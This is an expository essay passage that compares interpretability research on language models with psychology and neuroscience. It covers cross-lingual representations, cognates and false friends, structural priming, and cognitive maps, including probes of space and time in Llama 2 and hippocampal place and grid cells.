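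The significance of this similarity depends on how the model was trained. NLLB-200 learned from pairs of translated sentences, and giving "water" and "eau" similar representations is an efficient way to translate, so a shared core is close to what its training required. Llama-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku learned mainly by predicting text, so their shared features are more surprising, although large collections of text include translations and many accounts of the same subjects. People can also connect "water" and "eau" by seeing and drinking water. A common core may therefore arise because the languages describe the same things, whatever the learning mechanism.

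Intervention experiments are less comparable between models and people. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers changed the output language and kept the meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* did something similar by altering a small set of language features in a model's final layers. In the 1970s, George Ojemann and Harry Whitaker stimulated the cortex of two bilingual patients during surgery. At some sites this disrupted naming in both languages, and at others mainly in one. This supports partly separate access to each language's words, but the stimulation only blocked words and never made a patient name the object in the other language. Mathewson didn't intervene on NLLB-200, so his results don't show that the model uses the shared core to translate.

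### Words that look the same

Bilinguals and models could both share concepts between languages but get from written words to those concepts in different ways. Words spelled the same in two languages are a good test of this. Some are cognates, which also share a meaning, like "winter" in Dutch and English, and others are false friends, like "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch.

Bilinguals usually process cognates faster than other words. Costa, Caramazza and Sebastián-Gallés (2000) found that Catalan–Spanish bilinguals named pictures faster when the Catalan and Spanish names were cognates, but Spanish monolinguals did not. False friends either slow bilingual readers down or have no clear effect. BIA+ explains both patterns by assuming that both languages are active at once, so cognates support each other and the meanings of false friends compete.

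Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained models the size of GPT-2 Small on text that was 75% Dutch and 25% English, to imitate someone who learned English later. They varied which identically spelt words had a single embedding, the vector a model starts from when it reads a token. All other words had a separate embedding for each language, except in the model that shared every matching form. The researchers then measured surprisal in sentences from two reading experiments with Dutch–English bilinguals:

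| Words with one embedding for both languages | Cognates easier than control words? | False friends easier than control words? |
|---|---|---|
| All words spelt the same | Yes | Yes |
| Cognates and loanwords | Yes | No |
| False friends | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |
| *Human readers* | *Yes* | *No significant difference* |

Only the model that shared cognates but not false friends across languages matched people, and the researchers had to specify which words were cognates and which were false friends. Models that shared all identically spelled words, as is usual, processed false friends more easily as well as cognates.

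Frequency explains most of this. A shared embedding is trained on both languages, so the model learns to predict the word better whether or not it means the same thing in both. For false friends in Dutch sentences, a word's frequency in English helped predict its surprisal, and once the researchers accounted for that frequency, the advantage over control words was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06). Some psychologists similarly attribute the human cognate effect to encountering one word in two languages. But BIA+ treats frequency and shared form as separate influences, while in these language models sharing an embedding changes both.

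The test was also poorly suited to detecting interference. The human study of false friends had found no effect, so a model had no slowdown to reproduce. That study used sentences in Dutch, the readers' first language, where bilinguals tend to show weaker effects of the other language. And the two meanings of "brand" can compete only after a reader has seen the word, so they can't affect its surprisal, which is calculated from the preceding words.

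Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, asked five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether an English word and a Spanish, French or German word had the same meaning. BLOOMZ output "different" for almost every pair. The other four, three Llama models and Mistral, got every identically spelt cognate right but at most 9% of identically spelt false friends, such as "gift", which means "poison" in German. Always treating words with the same spelling as having the same meaning would score 100% on these cognates and 0% on these false friends. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 85% on false friends whose spellings differed slightly.

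False friends also trouble bilingual people, but mostly by slowing them down. A German–English bilingual may hesitate over "gift" without concluding that it means the same in both languages. The models' mistake may come partly from the prompt, which showed the same word twice and identified the languages only in the instructions.

Tanwar and colleagues also had the models choose which of two meanings a word had in a named language. For false friends, the wrong option was the word's meaning in the other language, and for other words it was an unrelated meaning. If the other language's meaning had competed as it does in BIA+, false friends should have been harder. The models did about equally well on all kinds of word, and cognates had no advantage. However, no model averaged much above 65%, and guessing would score 50%, so their general difficulty with the task could have hidden both effects.

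Context also affects which meanings people access. Elston-Güttler, Gunter and Kotz (2005) gave German–English bilinguals English sentences that ended in a false friend, followed by a word related to its German meaning. The German meaning had more influence on people who had just watched a film in German. Researchers could give a model a page of German before the same sentences and test whether features for "poison" become more active at "gift", which means "poison" in German.

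### Sentence structures that carry over

A bilingual's two languages can share grammar as well as concepts. After hearing "The cook gives a hat to the boxer", people are more likely to describe another scene with "to" than with the order in "gives the boxer a hat". This effect, called structural priming, also occurs between languages. Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp (2004) found that Spanish–English bilinguals used more English passives after hearing a Spanish passive. The two sentences had no words in common, so the usual explanation is that bilinguals use one representation of the passive for both languages.

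*Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) adapted these experiments to models, testing whether a sentence in one language makes the same structure more probable in another. The effect was strong between English and Dutch, but limited when the second sentence was in German. From English to Spanish, every model showed the effect except the smallest version of PolyLM, which was the only model to show it from English to Polish. These last two tests reversed the direction of the human experiments, so there are no human results to compare them with.

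The uneven results suggest that models share some structures between some languages rather than having one grammar for all of them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked directly at circuits in English and Chinese models and found evidence that models use the same circuit when the two languages handle a piece of grammar the same way.

Priming alone is weaker evidence of shared grammar. English "to" and Dutch "aan" both introduce the recipient, so a model with a shared concept for the two words could make "aan" more likely without representing the structure of the sentence. Researchers have raised the same possibility for people. Priming with a sentence that uses "to" in a different structure, such as "The cook drives to the market", could test this. If it worked as well as "gives a hat to the boxer", a shared concept for the two words would be enough to explain the effect.

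## Maps of space and time in models and in the hippocampus

Someone who knows where many cities are can work out relations between them without being told, such as that Paris is north of Marseille. In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats can do something similar, because they learn an internal layout of their surroundings, which he called a cognitive map, and not just a sequence of turns.

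Two years earlier, Tolman and colleagues had trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and opened 18 others. The most popular path, taken by 36% of the rats, led almost straight to where the food had been. But a lamp shone near the food, so some rats may have run towards the light.

### Place, grid and time cells

Better evidence came from recordings of single neurons in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described grid cells in 2005, and other groups later found time cells.

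| Type of neuron | When it is active | Its likely job |
|---|---|---|
| Place cell | When the animal is in one part of a room | Identifies the place and helps link it to what happened there |
| Grid cell | At many points that form a repeating triangular pattern | Helps track how far and in which direction the animal has moved |
| Time cell | At a particular moment in an interval, such as the fourth second of a wait | Helps keep events in order |

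A single grid cell can't identify a location, because it is active in many places. Cells with different spacings can together identify a location, much as circles with different periods can identify a number. If one group's activity repeats every 30 centimetres and another's every 40, the combination repeats only every 120.

Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that does this can walk three metres north and four metres east, then head straight home along a five-metre line it has never walked. A system that stored only a list of its movements could also work out this shortcut when it needed one. Taking a new shortcut is therefore weak evidence of a map unless researchers can also tell when the system did the calculation.

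### Coordinates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the Llama 2 models represent location and time. They gave the models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. They trained linear probes on these recordings to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a date such as the year a person died. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

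The map might come from the probe rather than from Llama 2. If Llama 2 represented only which country a city is in, a probe trained on true coordinates could still learn where each country is and place every city at its country's centre. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries, states or centuries out of the probe's training. For each name, they measured the error as the share of other names that the probe put closer to that name's true place or date than it put the name itself, so guessing would score 0.5.

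| Names | Variation explained | Error in the ordinary test | Error when the block was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 91% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 86% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 36% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 84% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the probe put its places in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model represents location, since features for larger regions could produce the same result. Predictions were much more accurate for dates in a left-out century, though that gap is easier to fill because the training data included the centuries before and after it.

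A model may not use the coordinates that researchers can decode from it. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that track location or date, and they regard their interventions on these neurons as strong evidence that the model uses the coordinates. But a neuron can help a model recall when a song came out without being part of a map the model uses to find routes. The coordinates may also reflect patterns in the text. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from how newspapers used the cities' names.

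The dates have no obvious counterpart in time cells. A model learns the dates in training as facts about the world, whereas time cells track the seconds that pass during an experience.

### Maps learned from walks

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained models with GPT-2 Small's architecture on a task closer to a rat's. The training text described walks around a 4 × 4 grid, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Each square had a random two-letter name that changed from grid to grid, so the models couldn't memorise a layout.

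The exploration model learned to predict each step of a random walk. A second model was given a walk that visited every square once and had to output the shortest route between two squares. A third started as a copy of the second and was trained further on partial random walks.

To find out at which layer the models stopped depending on the list of moves, the researchers erased the activity at all earlier direction words, one layer at a time, and had the models predict the last step of a loop. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the exploration model almost always failed when the activity was erased in an early layer, but always succeeded from layer 8 of 12 onwards. Linear probes could also read the squares' coordinates accurately by layer 8. The shortest-path models recovered only gradually and depended on the direction words throughout.

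Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration produced a map and goal-directed training produced a method that depends on the path. The erasure shows that the exploration model had moved the information out of the direction words by layer 8, but not that the model used the coordinates the probe found. Swapping the coordinates of two squares would test more directly whether it used them.

The exploration model also did better on new problems. It predicted the next step correctly 98% of the time on 5 × 5 grids. The second model was perfect on its own task but scored 0% when the opening walk had any other length. Even the exploration model didn't always rely on a map. After two or three steps it was always right, and it strongly tended to reverse its last move. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and rose above 96% after 30.

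Exploring without a goal seems to help rats too. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik reported that rats that had explored a maze without food soon matched trained rats once food appeared. But the models' training differed in more than its goal, because the exploration model learned from every step of its walks, while the other two learned only from the final route. Learning to predict each step may have produced the map, whether or not the walk had a destination.

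### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a 2020 model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, gives a more exact account of how a brain might build such a map. It represents location separately from what the animal finds there, and updates the location with each move:

new location = *f*(old location × matrix for the move)

where *f* is a fixed function and the matrices are learned. The model stores each observation by multiplying it with the location, much as Smolensky's tensor products combine a word with its role. When it returns to a place, it retrieves

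observation = sum over past steps of (similarity of current and past location) × past observation

Suppose it sees a cat, moves north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it now moves west, its location matches the first one, so it predicts the cat, although it has never gone west from the pig.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that this retrieval step is nearly the same as attention. They then changed a transformer in three ways to obtain a version of the Machine:

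- Positions alone determine where attention goes, and observations alone supply what it retrieves.
- The network searches only its past steps, using its current position.
- Each position comes from the previous position and the latest move, through matrices learned in training, instead of from the order of the inputs.

After training on many grids, some of the network's position codes were active in patterns like those of grid cells.

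The third change matters most for comparisons with language models. An ordinary model numbers its tokens in reading order, so the first and last steps of a walk round a square have different positions, even though the walker is back at the start. The result therefore gives no reason to expect grid cells in Claude or Llama. Whittington and colleagues also say that they connect transformers to a mathematical model of the hippocampus, not to the brain.

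Ordinary position codes seem to make navigation harder to learn. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (*MapFormers*, 2025) trained small transformers on walks around much larger grids and tested whether they could predict what they would find when they returned to a square. A four-layer network with a standard position code was right 82% of the time, and 68% on longer walks over larger, emptier grids. Networks that learned to update their position with each move scored at least 99% on both tests. A 12-layer language model with this kind of position code also predicted ordinary text slightly better than a standard model, but was not clearly better at grammar.

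### Places and relatives in larger models

Large language models train on text about almost everything, so they might develop maps without any special design. The evidence is mixed. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three kinds of problem: combining relations such as "left of" and "above", tracking which way someone faces after several turns, and following instructions to move a point. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

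Probes could partly recover relative positions and coordinates from the middle layers, but not which way someone was facing. The probes' accuracy fell sharply towards the last layers. The three kinds of problem shared only 12–18% of their spatial features. When An and colleagues patched a different position into the middle layers, the model's answer shifted to match. They conclude that the models' spatial representations influence their answers but are partial and short-lived.

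The fading is weak evidence against a map, because the last layers produce the answer, and the coordinates are no longer needed once the model has worked it out. A bigger problem is that probes recovered about as much spatial information from Llama as from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, despite a large gap in their scores. Qwen got 49% of the English relation problems and 62% of the movement problems right, while Llama got 4% or less on everything. Guessing would do better than that, which suggests that Llama failed to answer in the required format.

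In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Qin, Cohen and Reddy directly tested when models combine what they know. They gave 11 open models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) two facts, such as "The library is east of the museum. The museum is east of the station", then asked about a relation that followed from them. Other tasks covered families, ages and gene networks. Larger models mostly answered correctly, even when the names were made up.

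A model could work out each thing's place in the whole arrangement as it reads, as in path integration. Or it could store the two links and join them only when a question requires it. To distinguish these, Qin and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this:

- Original: Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
- Source of the patch: Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

Alice is Carol's grandmother in the original prompt and her sister in the other. The researchers patched the activity at "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt into the first. If that activity included Carol's place in the whole family, the model should treat her as Alice's sister. If it included only the link from Beth to Carol, the model should still treat Alice as Carol's grandmother.

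The models mostly still treated Alice as the grandmother, and results were similar across tasks, including the spatial ones. So the models seem to store links and join them later. The exceptions were mainly in the family tasks. When the researchers exchanged the roles of the two prompts, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions according to one prompt and some according to the other, so it had apparently worked out part of the answer in advance. The prompts also required joining only two facts, which is very easy. Calculating positions in advance would save more work in a long chain, which these prompts didn't test.

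Qin and colleagues also found that the models represent the arrangement separately from the names. When they replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with activity for "Eve" from another family, the model treated Eve as both Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. In most tasks, the activity at a name was close to the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for its role. This resembles the binding IDs in earlier studies, although here the role covers the whole arrangement. The sum was a less accurate approximation in some ordering tasks, and the examples they cite appear to be the three spatial ones.

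Qin and colleagues point out that the separation of structure from content also resembles the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus. But the Machine updates its location with every move, and these language models mostly did nothing equivalent.

People may not always use a single consistent map either. William Warren and colleagues (2017) had people learn a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that moved and turned them without their noticing. The shortcuts people took didn't fit any possible flat map, but they did fit a network of places joined by rough distances and angles. So the way people represent unfamiliar surroundings may be closer to the models' stored links than Tolman's term "cognitive map" suggests.

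### Counting characters along a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku does keep a running position in a task that seems to have little to do with navigation. Many documents start a new line before the text reaches a fixed width, such as 80 characters. To predict where the line will break, a model has to keep count of the characters, even though it receives only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how the model does this:

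1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. Attention heads compare this count with the width of the line to estimate how many characters are left.
3. It compares the remaining space with the length of the next word and starts a new line if the word won't fit.

If a line of 80 characters already has 74, there is room for "cat" but not for "elephant".

The model represents the character count as a position along a curve in its activity space, and attention heads "twist" that curve to compare the count with the line width. For example, if each character took up 4 degrees of a circle, a width of 80 would be at 320 degrees and a count of 75 at 300. A head that turned the count by 20 degrees would line the two up, so it would respond when five characters were left. Heads that turned it by other amounts would respond at other distances.

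Gurnee and colleagues compare the features along this curve to place cells. The features become active one after another as the count rises, each over a limited range, much as place cells do while a rat runs along a track. The resemblance is in this pattern of activity and doesn't mean that the model has a map of a room. Time cells are arguably a closer match, because the count grows with the text and restarts at each new line.

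The comparison also depends partly on the method. Place cells are neurons that researchers record directly, whereas features come from tools that favour few active units and so tend to cut a smooth curve into separate pieces. The curve is the better description of how the model represents the count. This circuit may vary between models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

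### Distorted maps

Gurnee and colleagues found strings of characters that disrupt Claude 3.5 Haiku's count, and they compare these errors to visual illusions. Errors also reveal how people's mental maps work. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to think Reno, Nevada, is east of San Diego, California, when it is further west. The usual explanation is that people remember which state each city is in and rely on Nevada being mostly east of California.

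| City | Longitude of the city | Approximate longitude of the centre of its state |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 117.2° W | 119.4° W |
| Reno | 119.8° W | 116.9° W |

A model that represented only which state a city is in would make the same mistake. To test whether the model represented only membership in a region, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries and states out of the probe's training. Their probes did worse when those regions were left out, so Llama 2 plausibly relies partly on membership too. But the average scores don't show whether it puts Reno on the wrong side of San Diego. A probe could also hide such a mistake, because training on true coordinates teaches it to correct for distortions in the model.

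Other human distortions would be hard to explain with any single map. People tend to judge an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark is to the building, although the distance is the same. Qin and colleagues produced a one-way error in Gemma-3-27B by editing a small part of its stored activity. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it named a woman from another family as Beth's mother. This shows that the model uses partly separate information to answer the two questions, so it could make one-way errors, but not that it makes them without such an edit.

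The clearest bias in An and colleagues' results appeared when models lost track of which way someone was facing. They then favoured common answers such as "north" and "east", which looks more like guessing from word frequency than the effect of a distorted map.

A model asked about Reno could repeat either the human mistake or the well-known correction from its training text, so its answer wouldn't show whether it relies on states. Researchers could use less familiar pairs of cities and replace the features for one city's state with those for another state, as in the Dallas experiment. If the model then changed its answer about which city is further east, it would be relying on the states, as people seem to.
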